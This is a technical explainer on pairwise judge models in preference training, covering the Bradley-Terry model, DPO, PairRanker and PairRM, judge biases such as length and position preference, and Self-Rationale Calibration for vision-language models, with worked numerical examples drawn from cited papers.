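# Learned judges that score answers in pairs, and the biases they bring to alignment data

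## How a judge's comparisons become training data

Developers train a language model in stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict text, using a very large collection of writing. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example answers. In preference training, an annotator reads two answers to each prompt and marks the better one, and the training makes answers like the marked one more likely. The annotators were originally people, but in much current work the annotator is another language model, called a judge model or judge. The model being trained, whose answers the judge compares, is called the policy.

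### One prompt through the pipeline

Suppose the prompt is "Why does bread go stale faster in the refrigerator?" The policy draws each token (a word or a piece of a word) at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can yield different answers on different runs. The developer collects two or more of these answers, called candidates. Answer A explains that starch recrystallises faster at temperatures just above freezing. Answer B blames the refrigerator's dry air. The judge receives the prompt and both answers and picks A. The developer's program then stores a preference pair consisting of the prompt, answer A marked "chosen", and answer B marked "rejected".

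The same steps are repeated for many thousands of prompts. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) count 34,000 pairs as a fifth of HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, so the whole set has about 170,000 pairs. A training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make each chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

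When a stored pair records only which answer the judge preferred, a narrow preference looks the same as a near-certain one. Some methods keep the judge's confidence and use it in training. For example, Confidence-Weighted Preference Optimization gives more weight to verdicts with higher confidence.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Most of the mathematics in this field rests on a rule for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and that the scores fix how often an annotator prefers one answer to another:

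$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The probability of preferring A to B is the logistic function of the margin, which is A's score minus B's. If A scores 2.5 and B scores 1.5, the margin is 1 and the probability is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. A margin of 0 gives 0.50, and a margin of 3 gives about 0.95.

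Scores of 101 and 100 would also give 0.73, because the formula uses only the difference. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state more generally in *Direct Preference Optimization* that shifting all of a prompt's scores by the same amount leaves every preference probability unchanged. Comparing answers to the same prompt therefore cannot establish whether a 2.5 on one prompt is better than a 1.5 on another.

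A developer fits scores to the data by training a network to minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, averaged over the preference pairs, where $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The loss is 0.31 for a pair that the network orders correctly with a margin of 1, and 1.31 for a pair that it orders wrongly by the same margin.

### Direct Preference Optimization

In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer fits a scoring network to the comparisons, then trains the policy by reinforcement learning to produce answers with high scores. A penalty with strength $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a fixed copy of the policy from before this training.

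Rafailov and colleagues showed that a single step can replace both. Their argument begins from a known result: the policy that best balances score against penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

where $Z(x)$ is a normalising sum over all possible answers. Nobody can compute that sum in practice, but it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Putting the remaining terms into the Bradley-Terry formula yields the DPO loss:

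$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

For each answer, the loss uses the ratio of the answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. The loss falls as the chosen answer's ratio grows relative to the rejected answer's. It can therefore fall even when both answers become less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability drops by a larger factor.

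At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are the same, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on every pair is log 2, or 0.69. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a margin of 1 requires the two log-ratios to move 10 units apart, which shifts the relative odds of the answers by a factor of about 22,000. Spread evenly over two answers of 200 tokens each, this shift changes each token's probability by about 2.5%.

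The size of each training step also depends on how the policy currently orders the pair. Rafailov and colleagues derive a weight that is 0.5 at the start, drops to 0.27 once the policy agrees with the label by a margin of 1, and rises to 0.73 when it disagrees by the same margin. Training therefore gives more weight to pairs where the policy disagrees with the label, even if the label is wrong, because the algorithm cannot tell a hard example from a mislabeled one.

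### Three kinds of judge

A **reward model** reads one answer at a time and outputs a number. Developers usually build it from an existing language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next token with a layer that has a single output. Afzali and colleagues did this with a network of only 125 million parameters, trained it on human comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, and marked whichever answer scored higher as chosen. Because each answer gets its own score, the resulting order cannot contain a cycle.

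A **pairwise encoder** takes the prompt and both answers together and outputs a score or probability for the pair. Like other encoders, it is a network that turns text into numbers without generating any text. Unlike a reward model, which processes each answer separately, it can detect a direct contradiction between the two answers.

A **generative judge** is a language model that writes its verdict, often with a justification. The developer can prompt a general model with instructions and criteria, or train one for the purpose. The raw output is text such as "Answer A is better", which doesn't show how much better A is. When the judge's probabilities are unavailable, *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) repeats the comparison and uses the share of runs that favour A.

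The costs diverge as the number of candidates grows.

| Judge | Output | Runs for N candidates | N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | a number for each answer | N | 10 |
| Pairwise encoder | a number for each pair | N(N−1)/2, doubled if it reads each pair in both orders | 45 or 90 |
| Generative judge | a written verdict for each pair | as for the encoder, but each run writes text token by token | 45 or 90 |

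A developer who needs only the best candidate can run a knockout tournament, which takes N − 1 comparisons for N candidates. But if the verdicts are not transitive (A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A), the winner depends on how the candidates are paired. Comparing every pair, which takes 45 comparisons for ten candidates, avoids this problem, but the developer still needs a rule for turning the verdicts into a ranking. PairRanker, a small model trained to compare two answers, has such a rule built in.

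### Why comparisons, and why models make them

The preference for comparisons over grades began with human raters. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used human feedback to train agents that controlled simulated robots and played Atari games. They showed contractors two video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. They used comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to give consistent absolute scores.

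They also tested whether comparisons help the learning itself, using simulated feedback derived from each task's true score. On the robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from the scores, probably because the scores varied widely in scale. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better. The case for comparisons therefore depends largely on how people rate, and it does not show whether a model compares more reliably than it grades.

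Labelling moved to models mainly because of cost. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, worth about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 of computing for the same experiment. Their contractors needed only three to five seconds per comparison, but two long answers about tax law take far longer to read, let alone check. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes human annotation as expensive and slow, and adds that annotators often disagree. Candidate answers are cheap to generate, so labels became the bottleneck.

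Some evidence supports using judges in place of human annotators. Xia and colleagues cite studies in which well-prompted judges correlated well with aggregate human judgments on summarisation, dialogue and other tasks. But judges rarely replace people entirely. In most experiments by Afzali and colleagues, for example, a small judge learned from human labels on 30% of the data before it labelled the rest.

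### Random error and systematic bias

Judges make mistakes, and so do people. What a mistake does to the policy depends on whether it follows a pattern.

Suppose people prefer A to B with probability 0.73, and a judge reproduces their choices but flips one label in five at random. The labels then favour A with probability 0.73 × 0.8 + 0.27 × 0.2, or about 0.64. A stays ahead at any flip rate below one half. With enough pairs, training recovers the right order, although the margin it learns shrinks from 1 to about 0.57.

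Suppose a judge adds 0.5 to the score of whichever answer is longer. If the shorter answer is better by 0.3, the judge favours the longer one by 0.2. Adding ten thousand more pairs like this repeats the same error in each one and trains the policy more strongly to prefer longer answers.

An error counts as random here if it is unrelated to the content of the answers. If a judge favours the first answer in its prompt, the resulting errors are random as long as the program shuffles the order. Shuffling doesn't help with a preference for length, because an answer is just as long in either position.

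Frankel and colleagues put the distinction into a formula. They compare the training step that a batch of $N$ judge-labelled examples produces with the step that unlimited human labels would produce. When the judge supplies all the labels, the expected squared error is

$$B^2 + \frac{\sigma_f^2}{N}$$

where $B$ is the size of the judge's bias, measured in the training step, and $\sigma_f^2$ is the random variation from one example to the next. With $B^2$ at 0.01 and $\sigma_f^2$ at 1, a hundred examples give an error of 0.02. Ten thousand give 0.0101, and no number of further examples brings it below 0.01.

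Reward models can still learn from preference data when many of the labels are random. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports training reward models on data with increasing shares of deliberately randomized labels and testing them on the RewardBench benchmark, where guessing scores about 0.5. With 25% random labels, the score was 0.804, close to the result with clean data. It fell to 0.757 at 50% and 0.722 at 75%, and dropped to 0.532 only when all the labels were random.

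Xia and colleagues, however, found that noisy labels hurt performance. They flipped 40% of the labels in a task where a small model learns to write positive film reviews, then restored the true label on a fifth of the pairs. A model trained on this mixture with ordinary DPO beat the starting model in 83.92% of comparisons, against 96.14% with clean labels. They call the flipped labels biased, but the flips were random and did not favor any particular kind of answer, so the gap measures the effect of heavy random error in a dataset of fixed size. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) also cites evidence that performance can be highly sensitive to label noise, and that the effect varies between datasets.

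Real judges' mistakes follow patterns. Xia and colleagues list known tendencies to favour longer answers, answers in the first position, and answers from models similar to the judge. *DeDPO* (2026), which concerns image generators, examined a vision-language model whose labels matched human preferences on 80% of pairs, and found identifiable patterns in the disagreements on the rest. Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, calculates that 738 independently drawn pairs are enough to estimate such an agreement rate to within 0.05 at 95% confidence, but the rate alone does not show whether the errors are scattered or all lean in the same direction.

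Even a small bias in the comparisons affects the reward model. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which analyses how human raters' condition at the time of rating tilts their answers, gives an example in which the preference probability for a pair moves from 0.50 to 0.53. A reward model that fits the tilted labels perfectly learns a margin of 0.12 between two answers that should score equally. Optimising the policy against that reward model can then make the tilt more visible in the policy's output.

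Removing a judge's bias requires information from outside the judge. Xia and colleagues have people and the judge label the same small set of pairs, estimate from the differences how far the judge distorts the loss, and subtract that estimate. They point out that adding a few human labels to a large pool of judge labels does not generally remove the bias, because the judge's labels still dominate the average. The correction has random error because it comes from few examples, so Frankel and colleagues apply only part of it when human labels are scarce. If the squared bias is 0.01 and the random error of the full correction is also 0.01, their formula applies half the correction, which reduces the total error to 0.005.

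## PairRanker: a small model trained to compare two answers

PairRanker is a pairwise encoder with about 400 million parameters. *LLM-BLENDER* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2023) introduced it to choose between finished answers, not to label training data. None of the eleven open-source language models the paper used was reliably the best. Vicuna came first most often, but on only 21% of prompts. PairRanker ranked the eleven models' answers to each prompt by comparing them, and a second model then merged the top three into a new answer.

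### Reading both answers at once

The program joins the prompt and both candidates into one sequence, with a marker token in front of each part. The encoder, Microsoft's DeBERTa-v3-large, turns the sequence into vectors, and its attention layers let each token's vector draw on tokens in all three parts. A small scoring network takes the vectors at the markers and outputs a score for each candidate. The result for the pair is the difference:

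$$s_{ij} = s^{i}_{(i,j)} - s^{j}_{(i,j)}$$

The subscript $(i,j)$ means that each score belongs to a particular pair. Answer A can score 1.2 beside B and 0.4 beside C.

Suppose two answers about storing cooked rice are identical, except that the first allows one day in the refrigerator and the second allows ten. A reward model scores each answer separately, so its scores must be precise enough to reflect one changed word. A pairwise encoder reads both answers together and can compare "one" directly with "ten". Jiang and colleagues argue that this matters most for short answers, which may differ by a few words and still vary greatly in helpfulness or harm. But reading the answers together only helps the network find the difference, and whether it favours the safe answer depends on what it has learned about rice.

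One of their side experiments fits this argument. A model had to write a sentence from a few given words, and a ranker chose among its attempts. SummaReranker, which processes one candidate at a time, chose slightly worse sentences than the model's default output, while PairRanker chose better ones. Jiang and colleagues suspect that short candidates are too similar to score separately. The two rankers were also trained differently, so the result does not isolate the effect of processing candidates together.

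### Labels and loss

PairRanker's training labels came from BARTScore, an automatic measure of how well a text matches a reference, rather than from people. Each training prompt had a reference answer, which ChatGPT or GPT-4 had written in most cases. For each pair of candidates, Jiang and colleagues marked the one with the higher BARTScore as better. PairRanker has no reference answer when it ranks, so it must predict from the prompt and the candidates which one would match better.

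With $z = 1$ for the better candidate and $z = 0$ for the worse one, they give the loss as

$$L = -z_i \log \sigma\big(s^{i}_{(i,j)}\big) - z_j \log \sigma\big(s^{j}_{(i,j)}\big)$$

As printed, the loss only rewards a high score for the better candidate, so a network could minimise it by scoring every candidate high. The paper's appendix calls the loss binary cross-entropy, whose full form also penalises a high score for the worse candidate. If the better candidate scores 2 and the worse one −1, the full loss is 0.13 + 0.31 = 0.44. The Bradley-Terry loss for the same pair, with its margin of 3, is 0.05.

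PairRanker's developers trained it on about five randomly chosen pairs per prompt, which they found sufficient. They also shuffled the order within each pair, because an encoder can give a different result when the candidates are swapped. After this training, PairRanker gave the same result in both orders for more than 90% of pairs.

### Three ways to pick a winner

When the encoder compares every pair of the $N$ candidates in both orders, the results form a matrix $M$ with $N(N-1)$ entries. $M_{ij}$ is the score difference in favour of candidate $i$ over candidate $j$ when $i$ comes first. Jiang and colleagues describe three rules for choosing a winner.

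MaxLogits adds up the differences:

$$\text{score}_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \big(M_{ij} - M_{ji}\big)$$

The subtraction also removes a constant position bias. If $i$ is better by $d$ and the encoder adds a bonus $b$ to whichever candidate comes first, then $M_{ij} = d + b$ and $M_{ji} = -d + b$. The bonus cancels when we subtract, leaving $M_{ij} - M_{ji} = 2d$.

MaxWins counts each candidate's wins and ignores the size of the differences. A candidate is compared with each opponent twice, once in each order, so one of six candidates can have at most ten wins.

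The third rule is a single pass of bubble sort. The program shuffles the candidates, takes the first as the provisional winner, compares it with the next, keeps the better of the two, and continues to the end of the list. This takes $N-1$ comparisons.

The table shows how much computation each rule needs for six candidates, along with results from three older text-generation tasks. For those tasks, Jiang and colleagues trained separate rankers and used larger pools of candidates. All three metrics measure overlap with reference texts, and higher scores are better.

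| Rule | Comparisons, N = 6 | Encoder runs, N = 6 | Summarisation (ROUGE-1) | Translation (BLEU) | Sentence from given words (CIDEr) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ranking | 0 | 0 | 44.56 | 19.29 | 15.48 |
| MaxLogits | 15 | 30 | 47.39 | 20.47 | 15.86 |
| MaxWins | 15 | 30 | 47.29 | 20.30 | 15.91 |
| One bubble-sort pass | 5 | 10 | 47.29 | 20.36 | 15.93 |

The bubble-sort pass needs ten runs because each of its comparisons uses both orders. Jiang and colleagues made MaxLogits the default and call it much better than MaxWins, but in these results its largest lead is 0.17 points, and on the third task it ranks last of the three methods. With six candidates, the bubble-sort pass achieves nearly all of the improvement with a third of the runs, and the saving grows with the number of candidates.

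The rules can still disagree on a particular prompt. Suppose A beats B by 0.2 and C by 0.2, while B beats C by 3. MaxWins picks A, which has the most wins, and the bubble-sort pass also picks A, whatever the order of the list. MaxLogits picks B because its large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. If C beats A instead, the verdicts form a cycle, and the bubble-sort pass picks whichever candidate comes last in the shuffled list.

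The sum and the count both reappear in Self-Rationale Calibration, which applies them to a model's own rationales.

### The main experiment

Jiang and colleagues collected 110,000 prompts from existing instruction datasets and had all eleven models answer them. They used 100,000 for training and 5,000 for testing. For each test prompt, ChatGPT compared all 55 pairs of answers, and the answers were ranked by how many comparisons they won.

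The answers that PairRanker chose had an average rank of 3.20, where 1 is best. Always using OpenAssistant, the best single model, gave an average of 3.90, and choosing at random gave 6.14. SimCLS and SummaReranker, which score each answer separately, reached 3.50 and 3.66. PairRanker's choice was at least as good as OpenAssistant's answer on 58% of prompts and worse on the other 42%.

PairRanker also did better than BARTScore, the measure that supplied its labels. Picking the answer with the highest BARTScore, which requires the reference answer, gave an average rank of 3.69. Training on many pairs may have averaged out some of the random error in individual BARTScore labels.

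ChatGPT was the only judge for these rankings. Jiang and colleagues explain that they could not afford a large human evaluation. They also say that ChatGPT saw the reference answers, although the prompt template they print has no field for them. The experiment therefore shows that a small encoder could predict ChatGPT's preferences better than earlier rankers could. The figures are now mainly of historical interest because all eleven models are long out of date.

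### Asking an untrained model twice

In the same year, Qin, Jagerman and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting*, made comparisons without training a judge at all. Their task was web and document search. They showed a general language model a query and two passages, asked which passage was more relevant, then swapped the passages and asked again. If both replies named the same passage, it won. If the replies conflicted, they recorded a tie. Each passage's score is

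$$s_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{1}[i \text{ beats } j] + 0.5 \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{1}[i \text{ ties with } j]$$

The Pairwise Ranking Prompting score is MaxWins divided by two. A passage that wins in both orders earns one point instead of two, and a split verdict earns half a point instead of one. The main difference is that PairRanker keeps the strength of each verdict, so a strong verdict in one order can outweigh a weak one in the other, while Pairwise Ranking Prompting treats every conflict as a tie, however lopsided it was. A developer who builds preference pairs with Pairwise Ranking Prompting would have nothing to mark as chosen in a tie and could drop the pair.

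Ranking 100 passages by comparing all pairs takes 9,900 model calls. Qin and colleagues also tried making ten bubble-sort passes, which takes about 2,000 calls. They measured quality with NDCG@10, which rises towards 100 as the most relevant passages move to the top of the first ten. On the 2020 edition of the TREC search benchmark, the 20-billion-parameter model FLAN-UL2 scored 70.68 with all pairs and 70.46 with ten passes. GPT-4, which ranked whole lists of passages in one prompt, scored 70.56. On the 2019 edition, GPT-4 scored 75.59 and FLAN-UL2 scored 72.42.

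Qin and colleagues then reversed the starting order of the passages. The all-pairs score barely changed, from 72.42 to 72.40, while a method that gave whole lists to GPT-3.5 fell from 65.80 to 32.77. The score for ten bubble-sort passes fell from 72.65 to 64.84, so saving calls this way makes the results depend somewhat on the starting order. These tests measure relevance to a search query, so they don't show how well an untrained model would compare two essays or two pieces of advice.

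### PairRM and its use as a labeller

PairRM is the version of PairRanker that developers adopted for fine-tuning. Jiang, Ren and Lin (2024), in *llm-blender 0.0.2*, date its release to 10 November 2023. It uses the same kind of encoder as the original, but its training labels are no longer BARTScores. The LLM-Blender project's model page lists six training datasets, including Anthropic's HH-RLHF and comparisons from the public website Chatbot Arena. The page describes all six as human preferences, but one, UltraFeedback, consists of ratings by an AI model.

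PairRM also accepts up to 412 tokens per candidate, or roughly 300 English words, compared with 128 for the earlier model. If a pipeline keeps that limit, longer answers are cut off before PairRM compares them.

The model page reports agreement with the labels in three judge tests:

| Test | PairRM (0.4B) | UltraRM (13B) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-J pairwise | 59.05% | 59.85% | 61.9% |
| HHH Alignment | 84.62% | 83.71% | 88.69% |
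| MT-Bench human judgements | 59% | 56% | 63.87% |

Random guessing scores 50% on the second test and about 34% on the third. PairRM came close to the 2023 version of GPT-4 with a tiny fraction of the computing power. ChatGPT, the judge in the original experiment, scored only 42.7% on Auto-J. The developers ran these tests themselves, and MT-Bench may resemble the training data because its judgements come from the group that published the Chatbot Arena data. The tests also covered judges from 2023, so the results are weak evidence of how PairRM compares with current ones.

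The data company Snorkel AI published an early example of training on PairRM's rankings. It sampled five answers to each of 20,000 prompts from Mistral-7B-Instruct, ranked them with PairRM, and used the top and bottom answers as a preference pair for DPO. It repeated the procedure three times, each time starting from the newly trained model. Comparing every pair of answers takes 200,000 comparisons per round, which is one reason a small encoder is appealing. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge, the final model's answers beat GPT-4 Turbo's in 30.22% of comparisons, up from 14.72% for the starting model.

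Its answers also grew from an average of 1,676 characters to 2,736. Snorkel AI acknowledges that PairRM may share GPT-4 Turbo's preference for long answers, and that length may have contributed to the result. With a statistical correction for length, the improvement is smaller, from 17.11% to 26.39%.

*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) kept the judge, the prompts and the starting model but used a new training method, SPPO. SPPO selects the top and bottom answers by their average PairRM score, the same idea as MaxLogits. It then uses each answer's estimated win rate as a numerical target. The further the rate is above one half, the more training raises the answer's probability. The length-corrected result rose to 28.53%, and answers grew only to 2,163 characters. The judge's preferences therefore cannot account for all of the extra length in Snorkel AI's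 model.

Other work has used PairRM in different roles. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) uses it to rank new answers during training. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) uses it in place of GPT-4 to compare generated summaries with human ones, after finding that the two judges gave similar win rates. Larger judges can do better. *SimPO* (2024) reports significantly improved results after its data was ranked with a stronger reward model built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

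PairRM was still in use when Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *S-SPPO* that it often gave extreme win rates to pairs of answers with nearly the same meaning. SPPO treats those win rates as exact targets, so it trains hard on differences that may not matter. In their tests with Llama-3-8B, SPPO's score on the Arena-Hard benchmark fell from 31.0 after the first round to 29.8 after the third, although its AlpacaEval results kept rising.

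Their remedy moves each win rate $p$ towards one half according to the similarity $S$ of the two answers, which a separate model measures on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$p_{\text{new}} = 0.5 + (1 - S)(p - 0.5)$$

A win rate of 0.95 between answers with a similarity of 0.9 becomes 0.545. This adjustment alone raised the final length-corrected AlpacaEval result from 44.79% to 46.16%. It also stopped the decline on Arena-Hard when combined with a second change, which keeps the policy's internal representations of the two answers apart.

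The correction assumes that answers with similar wording and meaning are about equally good. The two answers about cooked rice would probably count as nearly identical, so the formula would weaken the judge's verdict even if the judge had picked the safe one.

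## Self-Rationale Calibration: ranking a model's own rationales and training on the result

PairRanker chose among answers from eleven different models. In *Towards Rationale-Answer Alignment of LVLMs via Self-Rationale Calibration*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of ranking to several answers from a single model, then trained that model on the result. Their method, Self-Rationale Calibration (SRC), is for vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt and reply in text.

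Such a model can answer a question about a picture correctly while giving a rationale that is false, irrelevant or too thin to support the answer. Wu and colleagues found examples of each when they asked LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to explain its answers. Training that checks only the final answer would treat all of these replies as correct.

SRC first trains the policy to write a rationale before each answer. The policy then generates several candidates for each question, a judge compares them in pairs, and DPO trains the policy on the best and the worst. The last three steps repeat for several rounds. "Calibration" here means bringing rationales into line with answers, rather than the usual matching of stated confidence to accuracy.

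### Teaching the policy to write rationales

Public datasets of questions about images mostly contain short answers, so models trained on them tend to reply in a word or two. Wu and colleagues gave 57,000 questions from such datasets, each with its correct answer, to a much larger vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-72B, which wrote a rationale leading to each answer. A text-only model, Qwen2.5-72B, then read the rationales and discarded those that did not support their answers, leaving about 43,000 examples. Roughly half concern everyday images, and the rest concern charts, documents, mathematics and science diagrams.

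The text-only filter cannot catch a rationale that describes something absent from the image. It also missed at least one arithmetic error. One printed example asks for an angle in a diagram of a triangle and a pentagon. Its rationale ends with x = 180 − 108, which is 72, but the answer below it is 132. A single example doesn't show how common such errors are, but they matter because these rationales later serve as the judge's reference.

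Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on about 20,000 of the examples using LoRA, a technique that leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices. They kept the matrices small because they wanted to change the format of the replies more than the model's knowledge. They call the result the seed model, and they made one from LLaVA-1.5-7B and another from the newer LLaVA-Next-8B.

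The format of the replies affected accuracy. LLaVA-1.5's score on MMStar, the paper's main benchmark, rose from 32.1 to 34.7 when the plain words "Thinking:" and "Output:" introduced the two parts of each reply. It fell to 29.4 when tags in angle brackets marked the parts instead. Wu and colleagues suggest that such tags disrupt how the model generates language.

### Generating up to six candidates

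The seed model produces its candidates by sentence-level beam search. Ordinary beam search extends several partial texts one token at a time and keeps the most promising, whereas SRC's version adds a whole sentence at each step. It starts with five different first sentences and samples two at each later step, with a penalty that discourages similar continuations.

A program then converts each candidate into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It keeps the candidates that differ most from one another, up to six, because paraphrases of the same rationale would give the judge little to choose between. The set therefore may not include the reply that the policy would normally give.

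Suppose a photograph shows a woman and a boy standing beside a bus shelter, and the question is "How many people are waiting for the bus?" Three candidates all answer "two", with different rationales:

- Candidate 1: A woman and a boy are standing next to the shelter.
- Candidate 2: A woman and a man are sitting on the bench.
- Candidate 3: The shelter stands at the side of a quiet street.

Candidate 2 describes a scene that isn't in the picture. Candidate 3 gives no reason for answering "two".

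### Comparing candidates without seeing the image

The judge's prompt contains the question, the correct answer, two candidates and some factual checks on each. The instructions give top priority to matching the correct answer. After that, the judge should consider whether each rationale contradicts the image and whether it supports its own answer. The judge writes a one-sentence justification and a score from −5 to 5, where a positive score means the first candidate is better.

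Wu and colleagues found that the order of the candidates strongly affected the scores, so the program runs every comparison in both orders. Six candidates therefore need 30 scores, and with 12,000 questions in this stage's training set, each round can require 360,000.

The judge is a text-only model, so it gets its information about the image from the factual checks. For each candidate, a language model writes three questions about things the rationale mentions. The seed model then answers them using the image. One question about candidate 2 might be "Is anyone sitting on the bench?" If the seed model answers "no", the judge has written evidence against candidate 2.

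The weakness of this arrangement is that the model that made a false statement also checks it. A direct question may still produce a correct reply, because a model can include a false detail in a longer text yet deny it when asked. But if the seed model consistently mistakes the boy for a man, the check will confirm the error. Having the correct answer in the prompt won't help, because "two" is right whether the person is a boy or a man.

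In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured how often judges fail on such details even when they can see the image. They took correct answers and changed a visual detail, such as a colour or a count, but left the reasoning intact. The judge had to rate the original above the altered version. Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed in 30.5% of cases, and Flex-Judge-VL-7B, which is trained for judging, failed in 23.5%.

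Park and colleagues also asked each judge directly about the image. Qwen got both the question and the ranking wrong in 14.0% of cases. In another 16.4%, it answered the question correctly but failed to rank the correct version first. For Flex-Judge, the figures were 9.4% and 14.1%.

Self-questioning cannot fix errors where the model misperceives the image, but it might reduce the others because it puts the correct observation into the judge's prompt as text. Park and colleagues instead trained Flex-Judge to rank correct answers above altered ones, which reduced its failures to 14.3%.

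Wu and colleagues justify the text-only judge by citing *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that vision-language models are poor evaluators. That study only partly supports the choice. The models' verdicts differed greatly from those of human annotators when they scored single answers or ranked whole lists, but they did much better on pairs, which SRC uses. GPT-4V, the strongest of them, agreed with people on 77.3% of pairs, excluding ties.

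Chen and colleagues also ran a smaller test without images. GPT-4V agreed with people on 86.8% of pairs when it had only the text, and on 87.8% when it also had a written description of the image. The text-only models agreed with people on 54% to 73%. GPT-4V's results suggest that a judge can often predict people's preferences from the text alone, so a high agreement rate is weak evidence that a judge can spot a false description.

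Judges that take images as input were also available by the time SRC appeared. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) released LLaVA-Critic, an open vision-language model trained to evaluate answers, and report that its scores are about as reliable as those of GPT models or better. Such a judge could examine the image of the bus shelter, although Park's results show that it might still overlook what the image shows.

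### R-Scorer

Wu and colleagues were dissatisfied with the scores from open language models, even those with about 70 billion parameters. GPT-4o was a better judge but would have cost too much to use for hundreds of thousands of comparisons, so they trained a small judge, R-Scorer, to imitate it.

R-Scorer is a generative judge that writes a short justification before each score. To train it, the researchers had GPT-4o score 20,000 pairs of candidates from LLaVA-1.5, each in both orders. They removed anomalies, such as pairs whose scores changed a lot when the order changed, and resampled the rest so that the scores roughly followed a bell curve. They then fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on the resulting 21,000 examples.

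An appendix describes the scoring biases the method is meant to avoid. When GPT-4o graded single answers from 0 to 5, its scores clustered at 0 and 5, while GPT-4o-mini's clustered around 1 and 4. With six candidates and mostly two scores, many candidates tie, and there is no clear best or worst. Pairwise scores can separate candidates that would both have received a 4.

The filter for order effects removes pairs whose scores change with the order. These pairs are probably often close calls, so R-Scorer is trained on fewer of the comparisons that will be hardest for it. The filter also keeps any bias that doesn't depend on order, such as a preference for longer rationales, so R-Scorer can learn that bias from GPT-4o.

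The training prompt also differs from the scoring prompt described above. Wu and colleagues left out the factual checks to save compute. The first criterion is a match with the correct answer, and the second is how close a candidate's rationale is to a reference rationale written by Qwen2-VL-72B. The second criterion rewards resemblance to the reference even if the reference is inaccurate. A rationale that relies on different but equally good evidence could score lower.

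One of the printed training examples asks for the colour of a traffic light. The reference answer is yellow, and both candidates answer red. GPT-4o favours the second by 2 points because its longer explanation is slightly closer to the reference rationale, although GPT-4o also calls the extra details unnecessary.

For a question about a chart where the correct figure is 73%, one candidate answers 51% and the other 77%, and R-Scorer favors 77% by one point. SRC selects the best- and worst-ranked candidates even if none is correct, in which case DPO makes one wrong answer more likely relative to another.

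To test R-Scorer against other judges, Wu and colleagues collected 200 sets of scores in both orders and had people assess how well the scores matched human preferences. R-Scorer won 81.6% of comparisons with the original Qwen-2.5-1.5B, which shows that the training worked. It won 57.6% against LLaMA-3.1-70B and 42.0% against GPT-4o.

The other two results are closer. With 200 comparisons, chance typically moves a win rate by about 3.5 points, and R-Scorer's lead over LLaMA and its deficit against GPT-4o are both a little more than twice that. The evidence that R-Scorer is worse than GPT-4o is therefore about as strong as the evidence that it is better than LLaMA, although Wu and colleagues call its performance comparable to GPT-4o's.

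The results are also hard to check. A win rate of 81.6% would mean 163.2 wins out of 200, so the percentages must use some other total or an unusual treatment of ties. The paper doesn't explain how the percentages were calculated or how many people took part.

### From the scores to a preference pair

The program calculates a winning score $w_i$ for each candidate. The default is PairRanker's MaxLogits sum, which adds the scores from comparisons where the candidate appears first and subtracts those where it appears second. The program can instead count wins, which is equivalent to MaxWins.

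Suppose the judge gives these scores to the three rationales about the bus shelter:

| First candidate | Second candidate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | −4 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |

The sums are:

- Candidate 1: (3 + 1) + (4 + 4) = 12
- Candidate 2: (−1 − 3) + (1 − 1) = −4
- Candidate 3: (−4 − 4) + (1 − 1) = −8

The counts are 4, 1 and 1. Both methods put candidate 1 first, but only the sum separates candidates 2 and 3. When the judge compares those two directly, it gives one point to whichever is shown first, and the subtraction cancels that out. Candidate 2 has the higher sum because it lost to candidate 1 by a smaller margin.

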